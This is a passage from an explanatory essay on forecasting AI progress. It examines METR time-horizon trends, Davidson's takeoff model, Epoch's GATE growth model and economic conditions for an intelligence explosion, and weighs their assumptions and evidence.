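| Date with steady doublings | April 2031 | December 2028 |
| Date if each doubling is 10% faster | April 2028 | August 2027 |

These dates leave out small adjustments for cost, speed and unreleased models. Lifland's published median for this method, August 2027, is even earlier, partly because the model also assumes that AI speeds up research along the way. The table varies the requirement and whether doublings accelerate, neither of which can be determined from the trend itself. The forecasters' disagreement about the requirement shifts the date by more than two years if doublings are steady, but by only eight months if they accelerate, because the later doublings take so little time.

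Lifland preferred a second method, which replaces the very long required horizon with a list of gaps between a benchmark and real work. It starts from the date when AI matches the best human on RE-Bench, then adds the time needed to close each gap. The table gives median estimates in months, assuming the 2024 pace of progress.

| Gap to close | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
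| Tasks that take a person about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large, complex codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Vague goals, with no tests to check the work | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to leading AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Lower cost and higher speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything they had not thought of | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

Excluding the first row, Lifland's medians add up to about two years and FutureSearch's to about five. Their medians for the milestone were 2028 and 2032, respectively. FutureSearch's forecasters were especially doubtful about work without ready-made feedback, because AI systems doing RE-Bench tasks had checked their scores about ten times as often as human experts did.

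A list like this is limited to the gaps people can foresee. *Comments on AI 2027* includes the objection that forecasters keep discovering new gaps after AI crosses the old ones, as happened with chess. One reply there is that this pattern is real, but earlier benchmarks were more obviously far from real programming. RE-Bench is closer, but two of the three forecasts allow only three to six months for everything unforeseen, which is short given that history.

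### Does each doubling come faster than the last?

The accelerating curve attracted the most criticism. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less, the total time for n doublings is:

4.5 × (1 − 0.9^n) / 0.1 months

The total never exceeds 45 months, however large n becomes. The curve therefore reaches an infinite time horizon by December 2028, regardless of the starting horizon. A computational physicist who examined the model's code in 2025 pointed out how strange this is. If AI had started with a horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, reaching Lifland's ten-year requirement would take 52 doublings instead of 16, but only eight months longer.

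The critic also objected that the original model used exactly 10% in every simulation, with no allowance for error in one of its most important numbers. Its typical curves did not match METR's past data once they included the assumed speed-up of research. The critic fitted two accelerating curves to the same data about equally well. One reached infinity by 2030, while the other gave a horizon of only a few months. The second method also had a problem, because its simulation used dates supplied by the forecasters instead of the curve fitted to RE-Bench scores.

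In their reply, the authors agreed that a graph they had publicised did not represent the model's typical path, withdrew one of their arguments for acceleration, and accepted that dropping RE-Bench might be better. In a May 2025 revision, Lifland had already made acceleration more likely at longer horizons and added uncertainty about its rate. A better treatment of diminishing returns to research had a larger effect in that revision, adding 13 months to the simpler method's median. Altogether, his medians moved from August 2027 to February 2029 with the simpler method and from December 2028 to March 2030 with the list of gaps. In December 2025 the authors disclosed a coding error that had exaggerated how much AI would help research and made the median about nine months too early.

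They kept the possibility of acceleration because an AI that could do everything people can do would not fail just because a task was long. Its horizon should therefore be infinite, and growth would have to speed up to get there. In a note on the limits of the measure, METR (2026) calls this a good argument. It is weaker on METR's own scale, which counts absolute success, because people also fail more often on longer tasks, so even an AI that equalled them would have a finite horizon. The argument also doesn't support starting the acceleration at 15 minutes or setting the rate at 10%.

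The measurements so far cannot show whether doublings are steady or accelerating. From an 80% horizon of 15 minutes in March 2025, steady doublings give 82 minutes eleven months later and accelerating doublings give 95. Claude Opus 4.6's measured horizon was about 70 minutes, and another reasonable choice of curve could double that figure. By March 2027 the two paths would reach 10 hours and 38 hours, far enough apart to distinguish, but the task suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours. According to METR, an exponential fitted its data up to March 2025 better than a hyperbola, which, like accelerating doublings, reaches infinity at a finite date. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a later statistical reanalysis, concludes that the data do not settle which trajectory is correct.

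Without evidence for acceleration, the sensible default is steady growth, with some probability of a faster path. In Lifland's version of the simple calculation, the choice between steady and faster growth is enough to move the date by three years. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), from the AI 2027 team, depends less on the time horizon than the team's earlier forecasts did, and combines three ways of dating the automation of coding.

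### A broader index

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts scores from many benchmarks on one scale, avoids some of METR's difficulties. It doesn't require timing people on long tasks, and when models reach the top of one benchmark, Epoch AI can add a harder one. A broad index is also less sensitive to a few unusual tasks. METR itself resorted to wider evidence to judge GPT-5.6 Sol's ability, using other benchmark scores and the long-term trend.

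The index is harder to turn into a date because its points have no meaning outside the scale. A person can imagine what a system with a one-month horizon might do, but no index score corresponds to a superhuman coder. A forecaster could use models that have both an index score and a time horizon to estimate how many points correspond to each doubling of the time horizon. That conversion would depend on METR's measurements, which are uncertain for the most capable models.

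The index also cannot show whether growth is faster than exponential. A straight line in index points means that the time horizon doubles at a steady rate only if each point multiplies the horizon by the same factor. If points at higher scores multiply it by a larger factor, the index can rise steadily while the horizon doubles faster and faster. The index is more useful for checking whether a change in METR's trend also appears across other tests. It still cannot measure how well AI does the kind of work that benchmarks leave out.

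### From well-specified tasks to ordinary work

Almost all of METR's tasks have clear instructions, an automatic score and an environment that doesn't change while the AI works. To test how much this matters, METR rated its longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources or a changing environment. AI systems did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on both messier and tidier tasks. Jurkovic used these results to estimate how far performance on messy tasks lags behind performance on tidy ones. On tasks of under an hour, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did about as well on the messy ones as the best system from 15 months earlier had done on the tidy ones.

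If the lag stays constant, untidy work makes the forecast date later without changing the trend. For example, a tenfold error in the horizon shifts the date by about 10 months at a doubling time of 89 days, and by about 21 months at 196 days. However, even METR's messier tasks are far tidier than most jobs, because they have automatic scores and none involves working with other people.

A small experiment with METR's own software gives an idea of the size of the error. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the software's maintainers to fix problems in the code. One repair took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. AI systems succeeded about as often as METR would expect from the contractors' times, so a 12-hour horizon may correspond to between 40 minutes and 2.4 hours of work by someone who knows the project. This suggests that familiarity with a project matters as much as skill,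 although the experiment covered only a handful of problems and models from 2024.

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticises both the unrealistic tasks and the small, biased sample of people who set the times. In some versions of the measure, the choice of people can change the result enormously. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* defines the horizon as the task length at which AI and human success rates are equal. Compared with METR's participants, Claude Opus 4.5 gets the absurd value in the title. If better-motivated people would do twice as well on the longest tasks, its horizon falls to 36 minutes. Yet the estimated date at which AI matches people moves only from early to late 2026, so the trend again holds despite a very large error in the level.

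Differences between kinds of work are harder to dismiss as an error in the level. METR found that horizons for mathematics are similar to those for software, but horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen are 40 to 100 times shorter. Training may widen such differences, because developers can turn any automatically scored task into practice material. AI may therefore improve fastest on the tasks that are easiest to put in a benchmark. For this reason, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* treats software work that is easy to check as a separate category, and its author was surprised by how quickly AI had improved at it in early 2026. When METR judged the overall quality of AI's work instead of relying on automatic tests, performance dropped substantially.

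Reliability is a further problem. In the original paper, 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, though they doubled about as fast. For Claude Opus 4.6 the gap is about tenfold, but much of the increase comes from the flat curve. The gap shrank to about fourfold in the test that assumed perfect results on short tasks. Taken literally, the published curve would give the model a 17% chance of completing a month-long task and a 99% horizon of around 20 seconds, but the data support neither figure. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 very different tasks at each length.

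Trying again does not always make up for low reliability. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A company using it for such work would have to find out which tasks it does reliably and have someone check the results. Some jobs are worth automating only at success rates above 98%. Doubling the time horizon therefore does not double the amount of work that AI takes over. To estimate that amount from a time horizon, a forecaster needs to know how long people spend instructing the AI, waiting for it, checking its output and doing the remaining work themselves, which METR's horizons do not measure.

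## Can work be split into tasks that AI takes over one by one?

Task-by-task models treat work as a long list of tasks, such as drafting a contract or debugging a program. In these models, total output depends on how much the tasks AI cannot yet perform hold back the rest.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* traces the economic study of self-improving AI to a 2017 paper by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, who derived conditions under which automation would make economic growth accelerate or even explode. In their model, machines do the automated tasks, people do the others, and the economy needs both.

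### How tasks combine

The usual formula for combining tasks has a fixed degree of substitutability:

Y = (s₁x₁^ρ + s₂x₂^ρ + …)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1) / σ

Y is the factor by which total output grows and each x is the factor by which output on one task grows. The weight s is the task's share of total value at the start. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily people can use more of one task in place of another. If a task becomes 1% cheaper relative to the others, people use σ% more of it relative to the others. When σ is close to zero, the scarcest task determines total output, just as a factory with unlimited wheels can build only as many cars as it has engines.

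Suppose AI raises output on 90% of tasks a hundredfold and leaves the rest unchanged. If σ is 0.5, then ρ is −1 and total output grows by a factor of 1 / (0.9/100 + 0.1), or about 9. If σ is 1, the formula becomes a product, 100^0.9 × 1^0.1, or about 63.

| σ | Growth in total output | Growth if AI's output on the 90% were unlimited | Automated tasks' share of value afterwards | Growth if displaced workers move to the other tasks |
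|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63-fold | No limit | 90% | 79-fold |
| 0.61 | 20-fold | 35-fold | 31% | 63-fold |
| 0.5 | 9-fold | 10-fold | 8% | 53-fold |
| 0.2 | 1.8-fold | 1.8-fold | Almost nothing | 18-fold |

The automated tasks' shrinking share of value is an example of the *Baumol effect*. As some tasks become abundant and cheap, people spend a growing share of their money on the ones that remain scarce. When σ is 0.5, the automated tasks' share of the economy's value falls from 90% to 8%, and doubling AI's output on them again would raise total output by only about 4%.

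The last column assumes that everyone whose work AI has taken over moves to the remaining tenth of tasks, which then have ten times as many workers and ten times the output. At a σ of 0.2, this move raises total output far more than any further AI progress on the automated tasks could. Large gains are therefore possible even with a low elasticity, provided that people can retrain and the remaining tasks can absorb them.

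The evidence on σ is indirect. *GATE* uses a ρ of −0.65, or a σ of about 0.61, based on long-run estimates between 0.45 and 0.87 for the aggregate economy. Those estimates measure how easily capital replaces labour, which is only a loose guide to how easily one task can substitute for another.

### Davidson's takeoff model

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, used such formulas to estimate the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them. He weighted the tasks by their economic value in 2020 and counted anything a person could do remotely or that the brain does, including the mental part of a plumber's job. "Readily" means that organisations would find it profitable to reorganise their work around the AI and could do so within a year if they made it a priority. There must also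 be enough computing power to run as many copies of the AI as the work requires.

Davidson called the 20% starting point fairly arbitrary. A single success, such as self-driving cars, might account for 5%, while at 50% AI might already be transforming the economy. About half of the world's roughly $100 trillion in annual output goes to labour, so automating 20% of that work would be worth about $10 trillion a year.

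His central estimate was that AGI would require 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. He guessed that the first 20% of tasks would need 10,000 times less, or 10³² FLOP. AI has to cross this gap of four orders of magnitude during takeoff. Evidence from biology and machine learning only weakly constrains the size of the gap, and he considered anything from one to eight orders of magnitude plausible.

The speed of takeoff is the growth rate of effective compute in the largest training run. Davidson first calculated this rate by assuming that nobody used the new AI systems for work. Under that assumption, effective compute grew by 0.7 orders of magnitude a year until developers could no longer give a larger share of the world's AI chips to a single run, and by 0.4 a year after that.

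He then added *reinvestment*. As AI takes over tasks, the economy produces more and can spend more on training runs, while research on chips and algorithms speeds up. The model applies the task formula separately to hardware research, software research and the wider economy.

| Version of the calculation | Years from 20% to 100% |
|---|---|
| Four orders of magnitude at an average of 0.5 a year, with no help from AI | 8 |
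| Full model with further bottlenecks, still with no help from AI | 12 |
| The same, with AI speeding up research and economic growth | 5 |
| Median of many simulations with varied assumptions | 4 |
| The same, allowing for AI research to be easier to automate than other work | 3 |

Automation and reinvestment cut takeoff from 12 years to 5, the largest change in the table. The simulations shorten it further because they exclude impossible combinations, in which AGI needs only slightly more compute than today's systems use but the gap is large. Excluding these reduces the median gap to 3.3 orders of magnitude.

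The results range widely, from 0.8 years at the 10th percentile to 12.5 at the 90th. Davidson's own forecast for Open Philanthropy had an even wider range, from 0.3 to 20 years, but he kept the median at 3. He widened the range mainly because the model leaves out sudden jumps in ability close to AGI, which would shorten takeoff, and delays in training and deploying systems, which would lengthen it.

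The model also links an early AGI to a fast takeoff. If AGI turns out to be easy to build, the largest run will still be using a small fraction of the world's AI chips when takeoff begins. A developer could then cross much of the gap quickly just by using more of the existing chips. The median date for AGI itself was 2043, ten years earlier than Cotra's framework gives with the same compute requirements. (The AI Futures Project quotes 2040 for Davidson's model.)

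Effective compute has since grown about twice as fast as Davidson's simple calculation assumed. At Epoch AI's measured rate of 10.7 times a year, crossing a gap of four orders of magnitude would take just under four years, even without help from AI. That doesn't confirm a takeoff of three to five years, because growth in computing power may slow before AI has crossed the gap, and nobody has measured the gap.

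Grok 4 used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025. If algorithmic efficiency had tripled every year since 2020, that would equal about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, still nearly three orders of magnitude short of the 20% mark on his scale. At the measured rate, AI would reach 20% in early 2028 and 100% in early 2032.

If algorithms had instead improved tenfold every year since 2020, as the highest recent estimate would suggest, Grok 4 would already have passed the 20% mark, and AI could do work worth $10 trillion a year. But frontier AI companies were earning only roughly $20 billion a year in late 2025. Revenue is lower than the value customers receive, and companies take time to adopt capable AI, but these two factors seem unlikely to fully explain a 500-fold difference. Either algorithms improved less than tenfold a year, or the first 20% of tasks needs more compute than Davidson guessed.

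### GATE's three modules

*GATE* keeps Davidson's basic structure but has its planner choose investment. Its first module converts investment into effective compute. Better software improves every chip in use, while better hardware improves only new ones. About 30% of the computing stock wears out or becomes obsolete each year. With the default settings, new chips cost about twice their normal price if the stock grows by 25% within a year, and ten times if it doubles. These increases look too large, since the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025 without any such jump in prices.

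The second module converts effective compute, C, into the share of tasks that AI can do:

share automated = 0.1 + 0.9 × log(C / C₀) / log(T / C₀)

The model begins with 10% of tasks already automated. AI starts to take over more when effective compute reaches C₀, about 10³⁰·⁶ FLOP by default, and can do all of them at T, 10³⁶·⁵ FLOP. Between C₀ and T, each tenfold increase in effective compute adds about 15 percentage points to the share of tasks automated.

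More inference compute can partly make up for too little training. A task that calls for ten times more training compute than a system has had takes a hundred times as much inference compute to run, and the substitution works up to a training shortfall of about 300 times. The module then divides the available inference compute among "digital workers". One worker on the hardest task needs at least 10²⁴ effective FLOP a year, the output of about 30 H100 chips running continuously at peak speed before any further software gains.

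*GATE*'s requirement for full automation seems inconsistent with how it counts algorithmic gains. The requirement comes from Cotra's report, which assumed 2020 algorithms, but *GATE* counts gains only from the start of 2025 and describes no adjustment for the years in between. If efficiency tripled in each of those five years, the requirement should be about 240 times lower, which would bring full automation forward by more than two years at recent growth rates.

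The third module uses the task formula to add up the work of people and AI, then combines the result with buildings, machines and other capital. If the economy completes twice as much of every labour task with the same capital, output rises by 57%. The planner then reinvests part of the output, and the cycle starts again.

### Explosive growth and a missing $24 trillion

Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that with the model's default settings, world output grows by more than 20% a year once AI can do 30% of tasks. Growth passes 30% a year, their threshold for "explosive", when AI can do between 50% and 70% of tasks. The model also gives growth of 23% for 2027, which they consider extremely unlikely.

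The task formula helps explain where such growth comes from. The table shows the maximum increase in output over an economy without automation if every automated task had unlimited digital workers and other capital stayed fixed.

| Share of tasks automated | σ = 0.61, workers move freely | σ = 0.61, workers cannot move | σ = 0.2, workers move freely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.8-fold | 1.4-fold | 1.3-fold |
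| 50% | 3.1-fold | 2-fold | 1.8-fold |
| 90% | 45-fold | 10-fold | 6.5-fold |
| 99% | 2,000-fold | 100-fold | 42-fold |

With 30% of tasks automated, output cannot double without more capital, so growth of 20% a year can last only if automation keeps advancing. With the default σ and free movement of workers, increasing the automated share from 30% to 50% raises the ceiling on output by a factor of 1.74. The ceiling rises by about 32% a year if that takes two years, but by less than 6% a year if it takes ten. The early growth rates in *GATE* therefore depend heavily on how fast the planner invests.

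The planner invests far more in AI than the real economy does. Potlogea and Ho report that the optimal AI investment for 2025 was $25 trillion, or 24% of world output, while actual investment was only approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026. They suggest several reasons for the gap, including fear of regulation or taxes, the cost of robots, and companies' inability to capture all the benefits of their research. They also treat the result as some evidence that the world is investing too little.

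A simpler reading is that the model failed its first test. Unlike real investors, the default planner is certain that enough compute will automate everything. It also expects to capture much of the roughly $50 trillion that the world pays workers each year. Adding uncertainty and weaker incentives for research reduced the planner's initial investment only to about 15% of world output, so these changes explain less than half of the excess.

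Potlogea and Ho also tested a version that combines these two obstacles with a third, workers who cannot change tasks at all. Investors in this version saw a 50% chance that automation would never get past 30% of tasks. Growth was still 12% a year with 40% of tasks automated, about as fast as the East Asian economies at their peak, and it became explosive around full automation.

That late acceleration is more robust than the forecast for 2027, because the ceiling on output rises steeply as the last human tasks disappear, even with a low σ or workers who can't move. But it depends on those tasks actually disappearing. Epoch AI acknowledges in its announcement of *GATE* that the model lets software replace people at every task without robots, though in practice much of that work would require them.

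Other omissions also make growth too fast. *GATE* leaves out shortages of training data, laws that reserve work for human judges or lawyers, companies that hold back output to keep prices high, and the slow adoption of new technology. In the other direction, the model leaves out technological progress outside AI, and it cannot represent software that improves by many orders of magnitude while the economy grows at ordinary rates. Potlogea and Ho argue that criticism from both directions should make people less confident that explosive growth is either impossible or certain. That is reasonable, but the opposite errors may differ in size, and the test against actual investment shows a large error toward growth that is too fast.

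### Do jobs come apart into tasks?

Both models assume that AI can take over one task without changing the rest of the job, but real work involves handovers. If AI instantly does nine of the ten equal tasks in a ten-hour job, the job should take one hour. But if a person spends 20 minutes explaining each automated task and checking the result, the handovers add three hours. The job then takes four hours, so the speed-up is only 2.5-fold. Once AI can do all ten tasks and check its own work, the person doesn't need to spend any time on the job.

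In this example, partial automation produces less than the formula suggests and the last step produces much more. Outside contractors were slower than the maintainers in METR's small experiment with its own software. This supports the idea that handovers matter, since the maintainers presumably carried knowledge from one task to the next.

A modeller can answer that checking is also a task and add it to the list. This works while the amount of checking stays the same, but AI that writes a hundred times as much code may create a hundred times as much to review. Davidson's definition is a better answer because it is based on what AI could do after an organisation has rearranged its work. For example, a company might let AI run a whole sequence of steps instead of passing work back and forth between steps. Handovers then matter less, but the share of automatable tasks is harder to measure because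 nobody can observe the reorganised company in advance.

A fixed σ is also a weak point. In a review published by Epoch AI, the economist Ben Golub called *GATE* an impressive achievement but doubted that people and AI would complement each other in the same way throughout the transition. AI that does routine work can make an experienced employee more valuable, but a better version may later supervise or replace that employee. Golub warned that many of the model's qualitative predictions could be fragile if σ changed over time or varied across the economy. The *GATE* paper describes its treatment as much simpler than reality.

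The list of tasks changes too. *GATE* holds it fixed, although earlier automation created new kinds of work. Golub's example of new work is taking part in medical trials for drugs that AI has developed. Some economists expect enough new work of this kind to prevent full automation.

In the formula, new human tasks raise the share that AI cannot do. If that share rises from 10% to 20%, the ceiling on output at a σ of 0.5 falls from tenfold to fivefold, leaving aside the value of the new tasks and any movement of workers. But new work protects human jobs only where people keep an advantage over AI. For example, a drug trial needs human patients, but AI could do a new kind of data analysis from the start. New tasks are therefore a good reason to expect slower growth during the transition, but they don't show that it must stop.

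### Could AI replace whole jobs at once?

Companies might skip partial automation if handing over separate tasks is too much trouble, and wait for a general AI worker that can do an entire job, learn as a new employee does and work with little supervision. The share of work that is automated would then stay low for years and jump suddenly. Davidson acknowledged that his framework fits a collection of narrow systems better than a single general one.

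The models can partly represent this case with a smaller gap in effective compute between the first tasks and the last. If the gap were one order of magnitude instead of four, AI would cross it in about a year at the recent growth rate of effective compute. But ability would still rise smoothly with compute, so the models cannot represent a missing skill, such as learning on the job, that blocks most occupations until somebody finds a way to provide it.

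Evidence from 2025 and 2026 so far favours partial automation. The leading systems are general: one model can write code, solve mathematics problems and operate a computer. But METR has found that their abilities vary widely, both between software and computer use and among software tasks of similar length. Because of this unevenness, even a general system can take over work piece by piece.

The same evidence counts against another assumption in *GATE*, that all tasks lie on one scale from easy to hard and that AI moves up it as compute grows. Two tasks that take a person equally long can differ enormously in difficulty for AI. The order in which tasks are automated depends on how easy the results are to check as well as on compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* separates "narrow" abilities, such as optimising AI research benchmarks, from the "broad" abilities that the rest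 of the economy needs, and notes that narrow abilities could advance quickly without the broad ones.

AI research may be an early case of this. Kwa's estimate of the share of AI research and development that AI had already automated is far higher than the share of the whole economy that AI companies' revenue suggests. That fits Davidson's assumption that AI research is easier to automate than other work, but Kwa's estimate is a guess and revenue is a poor measure of what AI can do. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* lists direct measures of AI's contribution to research, such as the share of technical advances that AI systems produce, among the biggest unknowns and asks companies to publish them.

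## Will AI speed up its own development?

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine more intelligent than any person could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. He left out the possibility that better machines get harder to design as the obvious improvements run out. If AI did all of a company's research, progress would jump in speed, but it would keep accelerating only if each improvement sped up research more than the rising difficulty slowed it.

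### The condition for acceleration

Economists usually describe this contest with a growth model that Charles Jones published in 1995. Applied to AI, it gives the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, A:

growth rate of A = θ × R^λ / A^β

R is research effort, and θ is a constant that sets the overall pace. The exponent λ is the elasticity of the growth rate with respect to effort. It is below 1 if researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's work. The exponent β describes how quickly improvements get harder to find.

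If research effort stays fixed and β is positive, growth slows as A rises. Now suppose AI does some of the research, so that a 1% rise in A raises research effort by s%. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λs − β). It increases with A only if λs is greater than β, which is the same as saying:

r × s > 1, where r = λ / β

Here r is the *return to research*, the percentage gain in algorithmic efficiency that results in the long run from 1% more research effort.

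*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* expresses the condition as the total elasticity of the yearly absolute increase in efficiency, A, with respect to A itself. This elasticity is 1 − β + λs, where 1 − β is the direct effect of existing efficiency on new discoveries and λs is the effect through AI's work on research. If outside inputs such as human researchers and chips stay constant, A's growth rate rises when the elasticity is above 1 and gradually falls when it is below 1. At exactly 1, A grows exponentially.

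In the simplest case, AI does all the research, and doubling efficiency lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Then s is 1, and progress accelerates if r is greater than 1. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes this as the conventional model. The model assumes that whatever reduces the compute needed for training also reduces the compute needed to run the finished system, by the same factor.

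The threshold matters more for the long-run outcome than for the first few years, so a loop below it can still produce very fast progress for a while. Suppose λ is 0.392 and β is 0.476, so that r is about 0.82, and automation suddenly multiplies research effort by 100. Growth speeds up by a factor of 100^0.392, or about 6. It then slows, but each doubling of efficiency takes only 6% longer than the one before. If efficiency had been tripling every year, it would now improve 4,000-fold in under two years instead of seven and a half.

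### Estimating the return to research

The easiest way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of efficiency (A) by the growth rate of effort (R). This works when efficiency grows at a constant rate, because growing effort then exactly offsets growing difficulty. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, 2025) measures effort by the number of human researchers. It finds that AI software has probably improved faster than the number of researchers has grown, which puts r above 1.

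Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) showed in *Estimating Idea Production* that dividing growth rates can give a badly wrong answer. Their example was the chess program Stockfish, whose efficiency grew by 55% a year between 2013 and 2024 while the number of tests its developers ran grew by 23% a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives a return of 2.4, but when they fitted the growth equation to the detailed history of both series, they got 0.825, with a standard error of 0.15. Division works only when growth has settled to a steady rate, and Stockfish's efficiency jumped in 2020, when its developers added a neural network.

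They had much less data for four other fields. For each, they used a single figure for long-run progress and counted the authors who had published on the subject.

| Field | Return to research | Range | Result of simple division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | 0.83 | standard error 0.15 | 2.4 |
| Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 | 1.45 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 | 1.66 |
| SAT solvers (programs that test logical formulas) | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 | 4.17 |
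| Linear programming | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 | 1.51 |

The ranges in the last four rows are 90% intervals, and only the SAT solver interval is entirely above 1. That estimate is fragile because Erdil and colleagues assumed that algorithmic efficiency doubled every two years, as hardware does under Moore's law. They based this assumption on a paper on SAT solvers, which reported that algorithms contributed at least as much as hardware.

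Stockfish has the best data and the lowest return, 0.825, but that estimate measures effort in tests, which use computing power. It is therefore closer to a return to experiments than a return to researchers. The estimates for the other fields count people and omit experimental compute, which can make the return look much higher. For example, if efficiency triples each year while the number of researchers doubles, the return is 1.6. If experimental compute also quadruples each year and counts for half of research effort, total effort grows 2.8-fold and the return falls to about 1.1.

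Even a long record may not be enough to estimate the return to research effort. Erdil and colleagues had 66 yearly observations of productivity and research effort for the US economy, but the two series rose together so closely that the data contained about as much information as three independent observations. That was too little to rule out that the number of researchers has no effect on productivity. For AI software, a return near 1 seems a fair reading of this evidence. Unfortunately, 1 is also the threshold at which the simplest model's prediction changes.

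### Would AI researchers run short of experiments?

Millions of AI researchers would still have to test their ideas on a limited number of chips. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls this one of the strongest objections to an explosion driven by software alone. Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) tries to measure how serious it is. It combines researchers and experimental compute into research effort using the same kind of formula as task-by-task models, but here σ is the elasticity of substitution between thinking and experiments.

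If σ is above 1, more thinking can make up for a shortage of chips, and r still has to exceed 1. If σ is exactly 1, r multiplied by labour's weight in research has to exceed 1, so with a weight of one half r has to exceed 2. If σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling no matter how many AI researchers there are. Acceleration could then sustain itself only if ideas got easier to find as efficiency rose, but if they did, a constant number of human researchers would be enough to cause it.

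How much this matters in practice depends on how high the ceiling is. If the inputs are weighted equally, unlimited researchers could raise effort only twofold when σ is 0.5, but 16-fold when it is 0.8 and about 500-fold when it is 0.9.

Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They compared research compute per employee with the ratio of wages to chip prices. If companies bought much more compute per employee when chips became cheaper relative to wages, compute can easily replace labour.

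One version measured compute in FLOP. The other measured it as the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest model, because findings from small runs may not carry over to large ones.

| Data | σ, compute in FLOP | σ, near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Chip prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

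The two versions have opposite implications because chips became cheaper while frontier models became much larger. The price of a unit of compute fell relative to wages, and companies spent a growing share of their money on compute, as they would if it could replace labour. But the cost of a near-frontier experiment rose relative to wages, and the fact that companies spent a growing share of their money on these experiments anyway suggests that labour cannot replace them.

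Neither estimate deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu describe their results as qualitatively similar in every check, but with different chip prices the first version gives 0.89, which is below 1 instead of above it. At 0.89 the ceiling would be so high that it might hardly matter. They also had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. Epoch AI's breakdown of OpenAI's 2024 spending implies that it was closer to nine times training compute. Using the wrong ratio would not distort the estimates if the true ratio was constant, but it would distort both if the true ratio changed over the decade.

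The assumption that research compute is fixed at a third of training compute weakens the second version most, because it puts the same quantity on both sides of the regression. A close fit is then almost guaranteed, and the estimate of σ depends only on how headcounts moved with wages and chip prices. The estimate is also negative, which is impossible in the model, although it is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

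The main disagreement is about how large an experiment has to be. Forethought argues that better algorithms let each experiment use less compute, so the same chips can run more experiments every year. In the second version of Whitfill and Wu's model, this does not help, because better algorithms also increase the effective size of the frontier model that experiments have to approximate. The Transformer is some evidence for the second view, since its advantage over older networks grew with scale. But AI researchers might get better at predicting the results of large runs from small ones, which would be equivalent to having more chips.

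Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill call for new tests in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. A company could, for example, give research teams random amounts of staff and compute and compare their progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests this test and a much cheaper substitute, asking research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

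Human work can also be a bottleneck. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) sets experimental compute aside and separates two kinds of AI improvement. More efficient AI does more of the research tasks it can already do, while more capable AI takes over tasks that only people could do. If a 1% improvement in technology shrinks the human-only share of tasks by μ%, and AI labour is abundant, research effort rises by about μ / (1 − σ) percent, where σ is now the substitutability between tasks. With a σ of 0.5, s reaches 1 only if the human-only share shrinks by 0.5% for every 1% improvement in technology. If AI only becomes more efficient and the human-only share stays the same, s falls towards zero.

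### Loops through chips and the economy

All of these calculations hold the supply of chips fixed, but better AI can also help design chips and earn the money to buy them. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds a technological loop, in which progress in one research sector helps the others, and an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

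Progress can accelerate even if no single loop passes the threshold. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* applies the same theory to AI and adds up three effects. Suppose the loop through algorithms has a strength of 0.6. If higher income from AI pays for more training compute and data, which adds 0.3, and more experimental and inference compute, which adds 0.2, the total is 1.1 and progress accelerates.

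In a simulation based on recent trends in AI, Davidson and colleagues fully automate software research and only 5% of the work in other sectors. Growth becomes infinite within six years. A real economy would hit some limit first, but the result shows that, in the model, little automation is needed elsewhere once software research is fully automated. The result holds despite bottlenecks as long as task automation advances fast enough.

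Trammell and Korinek, who review the economics of full automation, are more cautious about research. They find that machines able to produce more machines would raise growth dramatically, while automating research would speed up that increase but might not cause it alone. This is compatible with the six-year result, which also includes feedback loops outside software. Loops through chips and income are slower than software loops because a large data centre takes about two years to build. A company's own loop is faster than the whole economy's and is already running, since better models bring in revenue that pays for more chips.

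### The 2026 calibration

In September 2026 *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* put numbers into the condition for the loop through algorithms. It splits s into two steps, from algorithms to ability and from ability to research effort, and measures ability in ECI points:

1 × 6.5 × x > 1

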